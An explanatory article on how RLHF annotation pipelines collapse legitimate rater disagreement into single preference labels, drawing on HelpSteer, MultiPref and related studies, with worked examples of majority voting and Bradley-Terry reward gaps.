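# How Annotation Pipelines Erase Legitimate Disagreement in Preference Labels

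## How preference labels are made

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Its developers then tune it to give answers that people want, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, paid or volunteer raters compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer. An annotation pipeline is the chain of rating forms, instructions, checks and filters that turns the raters' judgments into training data.

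Raters often disagree, sometimes through carelessness, but also because a request has two sensible readings or because one rater wants three sentences and another wants a page. Disagreement is legitimate when each judgment rests on a reasonable reading of the request or a reasonable want. A pipeline that turns every split into a single winner treats legitimate disagreement and carelessness the same. The finished data may then fit one reader's wants and situation (the assumed user) and favour one default way of answering, such as lists with headings (a house style), even if nobody chose either.

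Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A program can check a sum, but it cannot settle whether one model's short poem about an optimistic goldfish is better than another's, a question Lambert puts to students in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF. People also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in the accompanying textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

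### From a request to a label

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a request for advice on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that the choice comes down to personal preference. A request with two candidate answers is called a preference pair. Developers usually sample both answers from language models, often from the model they are training or a closely related one. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the answers in each pair from two different models in a pool of 17. The requests often come from collections of real conversations with chatbots, so the rater did not write them and cannot ask the people who did.

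Several raters read the pair, and each casts a vote. They can score each answer alone, say from 1 to 5, or compare the two directly, and the format affects what they report. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students judge the same 720 pairs in both ways. The preference implied by a student's two scores matched the student's stated preference only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer. Direct comparison picks up differences that scores miss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found that when two answers had equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

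Comparison is the more common method, usually on a scale that also records how strong the preference is. Only a scale with an odd number of steps has a midpoint for a tie. The HelpSteer2-Preference scale has six steps. A vote of −3 means that the first answer is much better, −2 that it is better and −1 that it is slightly better; 1, 2 and 3 express the same strengths in favour of the second answer. This is a forced choice because raters cannot vote that the answers are equally good, although they can mark both as invalid. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal votes and make raters look harder at small differences. As a result, a rater who has no preference must still vote −1 or 1, and the data record a slight preference that the rater did not have.

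Suppose five raters judge the necklace pair and vote −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The three negative votes favor the long answer and the two positive votes favor the short one. The long answer wins by simple majority. The HelpSteer2-Preference method keeps the three most similar votes and rounds their mean, −1.67, to −2, which means the long answer is "better". Either way, the label used for training is a single value that doesn't show that two raters preferred the short answer.

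Whether that loss matters depends on what the votes measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates three assumptions behind the usual pipeline: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the votes recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The third assumption holds when disagreement comes from random slips, which tend to cancel out, but fails when raters want different things, because there is then no single signal to recover.

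### What a reward model learns from the label

A reward model is a separate model that reads a request and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on the labels and then use its scores to train the language model. The traditional design follows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

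Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If the long necklace answer (A) scores 1.5 and the short one (B) scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 73%. Training makes the labels more probable by adjusting the scores to reduce a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the labelled winner. With A as the winner, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31. A gap of 3 raises the probability to 95% and cuts the loss to 0.05. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a lone label of "A wins" always favours a larger gap, however close the vote was.

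In a Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same number to the score of every answer to a request changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same request.

Many developers also drop the strength of the preference at this stage. Dsouza and Kovatchev report that most recent work trains reward models on binary comparisons alone, and Lambert notes that this happens even where raters used an eight-step scale. Wang and colleagues kept the strength in HelpSteer2-Preference and used it to multiply the loss by 1, 2 or 3. Their reward model then scored 92.7% instead of 91.5% on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons with known winners. Oddly, under this method the necklace pair's label of −2 would count twice as much in training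 as the label of a pair on which all five raters agreed that one answer was slightly better.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the labels favour long answers, the language model will tend to write them, even for users who would have agreed with the two dissenting raters.

Some newer reward models write an analysis of the answers before scoring them. NVIDIA trained one for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3 data and on votes from Arena, a public website where users compare models. Training rewarded this model for matching a "ground-truth" ranking of each pair of answers, so it too needed one settled label for each pair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that still learns partly from a teacher model trained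 with RLHF.

### How developers measure agreement

Raters who vote at random will agree some of the time, so a plain percentage overstates how well raters agree. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two raters each choose answer A half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, they exceed chance by 25 percentage points out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

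On a scale with several steps, some disagreements are worse than others. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance. On a five-point scale, the penalty is 1 for votes one step apart and 16 for votes four steps apart. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, chose this version of kappa because it penalises larger disagreements more.

Kappa depends heavily on which votes are included. HelpSteer2-Preference reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for its raw votes, which it calls moderate, and 0.878 after filtering out outlying votes and contested pairs. Kappa also doesn't show why annotators disagreed, since a slip of attention and a difference in taste lower it by the same amount.

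### The datasets that recur

Much of the public evidence on rater disagreement comes from four datasets. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released MultiPref, and NVIDIA released the three HelpSteer datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Size | Raters per pair | Where the raters came from | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2024 | about 10,000 pairs | 4 | 189 people, through the recruitment site Prolific | five options, including a tie |
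| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | 10,681 requests with two scored answers each | 3 to 5 (3.41 on average) | about 1,000 people in the US, through the data vendor Scale AI | each answer scored alone on a five-point scale |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 7,118 pairs | 3 to 5 | Scale AI | six-step forced choice |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 | over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, through Scale AI and the language company Translated | six-step forced choice |

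HelpSteer2-Preference covers the same requests and answers as HelpSteer2 and adds direct comparisons to the scores. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs, including some whose votes averaged out to "no preference", which NVIDIA releases but does not train on. Counted the same way, HelpSteer2-Preference has 9,125 pairs. Besides general English conversation, HelpSteer3-Preference covers programming (about a fifth of its pairs), languages other than English (another fifth), and science and mathematics (12%). For these parts, NVIDIA wanted specialist raters, such as people with a relevant degree or experience as software engineers.

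The HelpSteer papers matter because they include the rules for processing votes and the guidelines given to raters. Most developers publish neither. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer2 paper that Meta disclosed little about Llama 2's preference data beyond its size, over a million binary comparisons. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that developers' average transparency score had fallen to 40 out of 100, with training data among the most opaque areas.

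Even a well-documented dataset may lack the individual votes. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), few preference datasets have several raters per item and list their votes separately. HelpSteer2 at first contained only combined scores. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with help from the datasets' makers, which made it possible to see the disagreement that the combined labels had hidden. NVIDIA's rules show in detail how one large developer has prepared preference data for models it releases, but they do not prove what OpenAI or Google do.

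### Why developers want one clean label

Developers buy only a few votes per pair, partly because of cost. Lambert puts the price of a smaller preference-data contract at about $500,000. Three votes are often enough to pick a winner, but they cannot reliably distinguish a population that splits 60 to 40 from one that splits 90 to 10. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA began with three raters and paid for two more only where the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. NVIDIA used the extra ratings to settle disagreements, but would have needed far more to measure how people divide.

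Developers also have good reason to distrust individual votes, because raters misread requests, overlook errors and hurry. The HelpSteer2 paper argues that noisy data can make it harder for a model to learn what earns a higher score, and its results fit that view. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, in which a single rater had scored each answer. The comparison is only suggestive, because HelpSteer2 also used different requests and took its answers from stronger models.

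The Bradley-Terry loss function, as developers normally use it, requires a winner and a loser, so it can't handle a tie. This requirement is more a convention than a mathematical necessity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) converts votes from MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets into soft labels, which record the share of votes each answer received and count a tie as half a vote for each answer. The necklace pair would get a soft label of 0.6 for the long answer. But a single hard label is still more common, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), and majority voting is a standard way to produce it.

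Four practices produce the clean label. Developers take a majority vote or an average and pass on only the result. They discard ties and low-agreement pairs, whose votes differ by more than a set limit. They or their vendors remove raters who disagree too often with the consensus, along with their votes. Before voting starts, they also use a style guide in the raters' instructions to settle open questions about which length, layout, tone or interpretation of a request to prefer.

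## When disagreement between raters is legitimate

Whether a disagreement is legitimate or comes from a mistake or carelessness depends on why the raters voted as they did, which most datasets do not record. On the necklace pair, votes of −2 and 2 might come from one rater who likes to see the options laid out and another who wants a quick answer, or equally from one who read both answers and another who clicked at random.

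Researchers who study other kinds of labelling draw a similar line. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between people's labels, and avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the opposing views cannot all hold. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) classifies a difference as variation if the labels have valid reasons and as error if they do not. In preference data, a valid reason can be something a user might want, as well as an interpretation of a text.

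### What else can split a vote

Raters may disagree because one of them misses a factual error. If the long necklace answer claimed that silver never tarnishes, a rater who knew better might vote against it while another voted for it. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares votes by Arena website users with those of two experts. The experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of pairs in one sample and 79.4% in another, while users agreed with an expert on 73% to 83%. The paper attributes most of the disagreement between experts to requests with no single right answer, and most of the extra disagreement between users and experts to users' mistakes, including overlooked factual errors. In the second sample, however, users agreed with one of the experts more often (83.1%) than the experts agreed with each other.

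Careless votes can split raters over a pair of answers even when neither answer contains an error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot reply that only repeated the user's message. The same person scored the reply 47 out of 100 one time and 1 another time, and the paper takes the 47 as a sign that the rater had not read it carefully.

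Other raters read carefully but have no settled view, so they might vote the other way next week. In the same dataset, one person scored a stock greeting sent in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People with no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Finally, a rater may misread the instructions, for example by rewarding length after the guidelines said to ignore it. Such mistakes can be hard to distinguish from legitimate disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They treat this as a fault in the rating form. But if the instructions don't define the word, each reading is reasonable and the disagreement is legitimate. If they do define it, a rater who uses another meaning has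 made a mistake. Developers can therefore turn a legitimate disagreement into an error by adding a definition to the instructions.

### Hard cases

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had raters make choices such as one between a longer answer with a small error and a short answer that is entirely correct. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, and checked the results by hand. They collected votes from 377 crowd workers and from 20 raters with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom they call experts. They converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other.

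Among crowd workers, answers of about 100 words with one minor error rated 1074, and correct answers of about 50 words rated 970. Among the experts, the ratings were 1137 and 1029. With either gap, the longer, flawed answer would beat the shorter, correct one about 65% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Whether such a vote is legitimate depends on whether the rater noticed the error. A typical minor error was an invented name, such as a meditation teacher called John Zen in an answer about stress. A rater who notices the invention and still prefers the fuller advice has weighed a flaw against a benefit, as many users would, but a rater who thinks John Zen is real has made a mistake. Most of Wu and Aji's raters probably missed the errors, since long answers with one minor error were rated almost as highly as long answers with none (1074 against 1091 among crowd workers). Wu and Aji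 conclude that people rarely check facts unless an error is glaring. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) likewise finds that factual errors lowered raters' overall scores much less than refusals did.

Whether disagreement is legitimate also depends on the stakes. Accepting a wrong drug dose in exchange for more detail would be hard to call reasonable. Yet *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical questions, finds that the answers raters preferred were systematically longer even when they were no better on safety-critical measures. Preference and safety-critical quality were negatively associated.

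Some questions seem to have one correct answer but have two. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The answer is 1957 if the question refers to the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it refers to the country that also took in Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A fact-checker who knew only one of these dates would mark a legitimate vote for the other as an error.

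Expertise changes what raters look for, but it does not remove all disagreement. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), experts who explained their choices in writing named completeness as a deciding factor twice as often as non-expert annotators. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) reports that when subject experts did not agree on a best answer, the question often allowed more than one legitimate framing.

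### What raters in two datasets disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues' study of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets is the most detailed on why raters disagree over chatbot answers. They counted a pair of answers as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, but left out pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

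The two percentages are not directly comparable. MultiPref has four votes on every pair and HelpSteer2 usually has three, and each extra vote is another chance for someone to dissent. Zhang and colleagues also had to infer the HelpSteer2 preferences from separate scores for each answer. A rater who gave both answers a 4 counted as having no preference, although raters often prefer one of two answers they score equally.

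To find the causes, they read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the disagreements into ten categories. A pair could belong to several.

| Cause | What the raters differed over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | how much detail, explanation or example to give | 38% | 44% |
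| Format | whether and how to use paragraphs, lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | how much knowledge to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | whether safety concerns justify a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | whether to decline a task as impossible for the model | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | whether to carry out the request at all | 5% | 4% |
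| Refuse or refuse | which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | false statements and broken output | 14% | 24% |

In one underspecified task, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a server for PostgreSQL, a database program. A user might want either of the two answers: in one, the chatbot introduced itself as a server designed to be robust and scalable, and in the other, it displayed a server's command prompt and waited for input.

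Raters split over the format of two answers to a user who asked how Chongqing hot pot differs from Chengdu hot pot. One answer compared the dishes by spiciness, broth and dipping sauces in a numbered list, and the other described each dish under its own heading. The list makes it easier to compare the dishes, while the headings make it easier to learn about one of them.

Five of the ten categories concern style or interpretation, including verbosity, the most common cause in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than errors. They estimate that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified requests influenced over 75% of disagreements. The legitimate share could be lower because the categories overlap. The percentages in each column add up to about 160%, so a pair counted under verbosity could also contain an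 error that decided one rater's vote.

The category of a disagreement also doesn't settle whether a particular vote was reasonable. In the capabilities category, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an oddly typed sum, three times nine minus seven. One answer said that it was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered an interpretation. A rater who preferred the first answer had probably overlooked that the sum has a solution. But a disagreement over an error can be legitimate if both raters saw the error and differed over how much it mattered.

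The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, a frequency of 38% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. The datasets differ partly because their requests differ. MultiPref includes some requests from a collection designed to test harmful behaviour, which probably explains why refusals feature so much more there.

Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders agreed far more than chance would predict, but they often assigned different causes to the same disagreement.

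A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers without asking the raters. Weber-Genzel and colleagues warn that reasons assigned afterwards may not be the original annotators' own. Almost any two chatbot answers differ in length, so a careless vote can easily look like a preference about verbosity. The study would be more convincing if the researchers had also coded pairs on which raters agreed. If those pairs differed in length and format just as often, these differences would explain much less of the disagreement.

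### Raters who disagree with themselves

If raters' votes change from week to week, some of what Zhang and colleagues classify as taste may not last. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in two datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries scored chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests were. They found cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items, and called the scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The scores were inconsistent in 19.9% of 683 cases in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 cases in PluriHarms. In the most extreme example, one rater gave a request for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety controls a score of 100 and a reworded version of the same request a score of 0.

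From the inconsistent PRISM cases, they picked out 44 in which the request and answer were identical both times. They classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 the other. A neutral answer can seem balanced one day and evasive another. Another 9% appeared to be failures in carrying out the task, and only one case looked like a genuine preference.

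Genuine preferences may still be common. All 44 cases were already inconsistent by at least 15 points, so the sample would have excluded most raters with settled views. Scores can also change without affecting a comparison, as when a rater in a generous mood gives both answers ten extra points and still prefers the same one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers can be more direct, and that many such judgments probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about abstract or value-laden questions.

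Raters' inconsistency may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may come from the scale, because someone who scores most requests near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

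*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides evidence closer to preference data. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The requests came from the raters' own ChatGPT histories, so the raters did not have to guess who was asking or why.

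With 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%, and the uncertainty is greater because the votes came from ten people. The remaining 32% includes votes that moved to "about the same", so the share of complete reversals may be lower.

Raters can be much steadier on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Different raters agreed much less well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. These raters had stable views that differed from one another's, but preferences may be less stable than similarity judgments.

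The evidence on self-consistency suggests that 39% and 24% overstate how often raters have lasting differences, because some dissenting votes would disappear if the same people voted again. It gives no reason, though, to doubt the taxonomy's evidence that answers differ in length and format and that people care about both. Pairs with strong preferences on both sides are a safer guide to lasting differences, and Zhang and colleagues found these in only 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Even some of those splits might not last. If each of two opposed raters had a 74% chance of repeating a strong preference, both would do so only about 55% of the time.

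Unstable votes still do not justify a confident label. If raters keep changing their minds about the necklace pair, the two answers are probably about equally good, and labeling the long one as better is misleading.

### Tests that separate the kinds

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a single round of anonymous forced-choice votes cannot show why raters disagree. Suppose a large group splits evenly between two answers. Every rater might be choosing at random. Half might always prefer one answer and half the other. Or they might all have no preference and have picked an answer only because the form required it. The expected votes are the same in all three cases, so collecting more votes of this kind will not distinguish them.

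Asking the same people again does help. Let D_different be the chance that two different raters disagree on a pair, and D_same the chance that one rater gives opposite votes on two occasions. Saravanan and colleagues show that

D_different − D_same = τ / 2,

where τ (tau) measures lasting disagreement. To calculate it, code a vote for one answer as +1 and a vote for the other as −1, and find each rater's average over many hypothetical repeats. Tau is the variance of those averages across raters. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies and 1 if the group splits evenly into two camps that never waver.

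Suppose 60% of all votes on the necklace pair favour the long answer. Two randomly chosen raters will then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If individual raters also contradict themselves 48% of the time, tau is 0 and all the disagreement is noise. If they contradict themselves 20% of the time, the gap is 28 percentage points and tau is 0.56, so more than half of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

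The equation also shows why a repeat rate of 68% means little without a rate of disagreement between different people to compare it with. The memory study has no such rate, because each person judged answers to their own requests. The 68% figure also cannot apply everywhere. Under this model, people cannot disagree with themselves more often than they disagree with others, so where two experts disagree on only 10% to 20% of pairs, as they did on Arena, each expert's votes must be more stable than those in the memory study.

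Repeat votes still cannot reveal which raters had no preference and simply picked one answer, so the form also needs an option to abstain or declare a tie. Saravanan and colleagues tested repeat votes and abstentions together on simulated data, where they knew the true cause of each split. Ordinary votes alone identified the cause barely better than chance, and only the combination identified all the causes reliably. But they simulated 512 ordinary votes on each pair, whereas developers usually buy three to five. In practice, the method is better suited to estimating how much of the disagreement in a category of requests is lasting than to classifying individual pairs.

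An easier option is to require more than one dissenter. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied HelpSteer2 pairs on which at least two raters had rejected the majority's choice, reasoning that two people are less likely to be careless in the same way. The necklace pair, with its three-to-two vote, would qualify, but a pair with only three votes never could, because at most one rater can dissent from the majority. Two raters can also easily overlook the same plausible-sounding error.

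Researchers can also look for patterns across many items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation caused by difficult items from variation caused by stable differences between annotators. In its case study, annotators had consistent tendencies, and certain pairs regularly agreed or disagreed, which random error would not produce. But consistent votes aren't necessarily reasonable, since a rater who always misreads an instruction will also be consistent.

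Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked four annotators to label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons made sense, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if the annotator who chose it no longer accepted any of the reasons for it.

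In one item, the first sentence said a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said it could cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the second sentence followed from the first, apparently after confusing dollars with cents. That annotator and the other three all later rejected the label. Overall, annotators still endorsed 89% of their reasons. Removing the labels they no longer supported raised agreement from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.50, and keeping only those their colleagues endorsed raised it to 0.69. Even then, many items had more than one valid label, and the average was 1.28 per item. Errors and legitimate variation were both common, although the researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed.

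Like a majority vote, checks by colleagues could remove a reasonable preference because few people share it. Self-checks avoid this problem, but they depend on raters knowing why they voted as they did. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* finds that raters struggle to separate particular qualities from their overall impression. For example, someone who dislikes an answer may assume it contains more errors.

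Chua and colleagues showed 20 Malaysian participants three answers to each of 107 value-laden requests and asked which were acceptable and why. Three people judged each request. For 79% of the requests, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would have produced the same result for about 80% of requests. The written explanations are better evidence, because participants gave coherent practical or cultural reasons for accepting answers that a single-winner rule would have discarded.

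When an answer makes a factual claim, a developer can check it, tell the raters about any error and ask them to vote again. Raters who missed the error can then change their votes, while those who knowingly accepted it can keep theirs. This would settle the John Zen case. It helps little in the case of the gold and silver necklaces, where the raters disagree about how much advice they want, and it can mislead when a question has more than one correct answer.

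Raters who disagree about whether coffee is good for you may be picturing different people. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when raters know more about the user. Of 3,580 requests from five datasets used to evaluate language models, 76% were open-ended and 18% lacked essential information. For requests that needed more context, language models wrote follow-up questions, such as whether the user has high blood pressure, and answers to them.

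Three human raters then judged each example in comparisons between three pairs of models. When the answers stayed the same and only the raters received the context, the average share of raters who sided with the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, from 71% to 75% in one comparison. None of these increases was statistically significant. When the models also received the context, the increases ranged from 3 to 9 points, and only the largest was significant. Raters who had the context also cited style, length or tone less often.

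The test probably overstates the effect of context, because raters who received context had to start by checking whether each answer met the user's stated needs. That checklist could have raised agreement by itself. Most of the disagreement still remained, so missing context explains only part of it. If raters agree once they know who is asking, they had been imagining different users. If they still disagree, the cause may be taste, values or noise, and repeat votes can show how much of the disagreement lasts.

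## Majority voting and averaging

Repeat votes can show how much disagreement persists, but only if the developer keeps them. Most pipelines replace them with a majority choice or an average before training.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, 40% prefer B, and nobody makes mistakes. A developer picks three raters at random. The probability that all three choose A is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority label is therefore "A wins" 64.8% of the time. This rises to 68.3% with five raters and 97.9% with 101, and a very large panel would pick A almost every time.

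Majority voting produces the same label, "A wins", whether people divide 60 to 40 or 90 to 10. Sometimes even the individual votes don't show the split, since three raters drawn from a 60–40 population all agree 28% of the time. The label also omits who dissented, so nobody can check later whether the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

Taking the majority vote of more raters identifies the popular answer more reliably but loses more information about how divided the raters were. If 40% of raters prefer B on each of many similar pairs and a developer collects one vote per pair, 40% of the labels favour B, and a model can learn from them that opinion is divided. Five-rater majorities cut B's share of the labels to 32%, and 101-rater majorities cut it to 2%.

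### From labels to reward gaps

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these shares into scores. Let d be the reward gap r_A − r_B, and let s be the share of labels that favour A. The average loss is

−s × ln(logistic(d)) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − logistic(d)).

The slope of the loss is logistic(d) − s, so the loss is lowest where the model's predicted probability equals s, which happens at d = ln(s / (1 − s)). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes more generally how training adjusts the reward model's win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the data. A model trained on all the votes for the 60–40 pair therefore tends towards a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41.

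| Votes behind each label | Labels that favour A | Reward gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, or all votes kept separately | 60% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 68.3% | 0.77 |
| 101 | 97.9% | 3.8 |
| Everyone | 100% | no limit |

In the last row, s is 1 and the slope is negative at every gap, so the loss sets no limit on the gap, just as with a single pair that is always labeled "A wins". *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure of Bradley-Terry models in which the predicted probabilities converge to 1 and the score gap grows excessively.

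In practice, gaps stay finite because training stops after a limited number of steps and a model cannot adjust its score for one pair without affecting its scores for similar ones. The table assumes many comparable pairs with the same split. If a dataset has only a few such pairs, their labels might all agree by chance.

Even with a gap of 0.41, the finished language model may never write B for anyone. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) considers a reward model that perfectly reflects a 51–49 split. If training only maximises the reward, the language model will always give the majority's answer, because that answer scores slightly higher.

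Developers usually add a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. With only two possible answers, the optimum multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If the model starts at even odds and β is 1, a gap of 0.41 makes it write A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time. If the model wrote A 90% of the time before training, it ends at 93% even with β at 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse" and attribute the bias to the penalty's dependence on the starting model. Keeping every vote preserves the minority's preference in the reward model, but the next stage of training can still remove it.

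### What an average keeps

An average keeps some information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. If three raters vote −1, −1 and 3 on HelpSteer2-Preference's six-step scale, the majority slightly prefers the first answer, but the mean is 0.33 in favour of the second. One rater's strong preference outweighs two weak ones, which may be the fairer result if the other two raters would hardly notice the difference.

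The size of a rating may reflect only how a person uses the scale. A rater who habitually votes −3 or 3 has three times the influence on the average of one who votes −1 or 1, even if the two feel equally strongly.

A split panel and an indifferent one can have the same average. Votes of −3, −3, 3 and 3 have a mean of 0, and so do votes of −1, −1, 1 and 1. In the first case, half of the users would get an answer much worse than the one they wanted, while in the second it hardly matters which answer they get. Recording the variance alongside the mean would separate the two cases, since it is 9 for the first panel and 1 for the second, but a pipeline that passes on only one number cannot include both.

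Averaging the scores that raters give each answer also erases disagreement. An answer that two raters score 5 and two score 1 gets a mean of 3, the same as an answer that all four score 3.

### Where the criticism came from

Researchers criticized majority labels in other fields before they turned to chatbots. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) is an influential statement of this criticism. It builds on earlier work by Alm, who argued in 2011 that subjective tasks neither allow nor need a single true label, and by Aroyo and Welty, who in 2013 connected disagreement with ambiguity in the text.

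Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues considered judgments such as whether a post is hateful. People who have lived in a community may read posts about it differently from outsiders, but few of them work on general crowdsourcing sites, so the majority will usually outvote them. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also object that majority voting treats each judgment as independent, even though one person's judgments tend to follow from the same values.

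Its other objection is that majority labels can be inconsistent. If different panels judge two posts that contain the same phrase, one panel may find the phrase offensive and the other may not. The two labels then contradict each other, even though every annotator may have been consistent. In the 60–40 example, two three-rater panels would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. A useful side effect for a reward model is that these contradictory labels keep the reward gap from growing without limit.

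Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues instead trained a classifier with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each annotator, taking a majority vote of the outputs only at the end. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, judged by 18 annotators, and a set of Reddit posts in which 82 annotators had marked emotions. Across seven yes-or-no tasks, this classifier predicted the majority label as well as or better than one trained on majority labels. Disagreement among its outputs also tracked disagreement among the annotators better than standard uncertainty measures did.

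Training one model per person takes a lot of resources, and later work looks for methods that need fewer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. It finds that this works better on subjective classification tasks than either majority labels or a separate model for each annotator.

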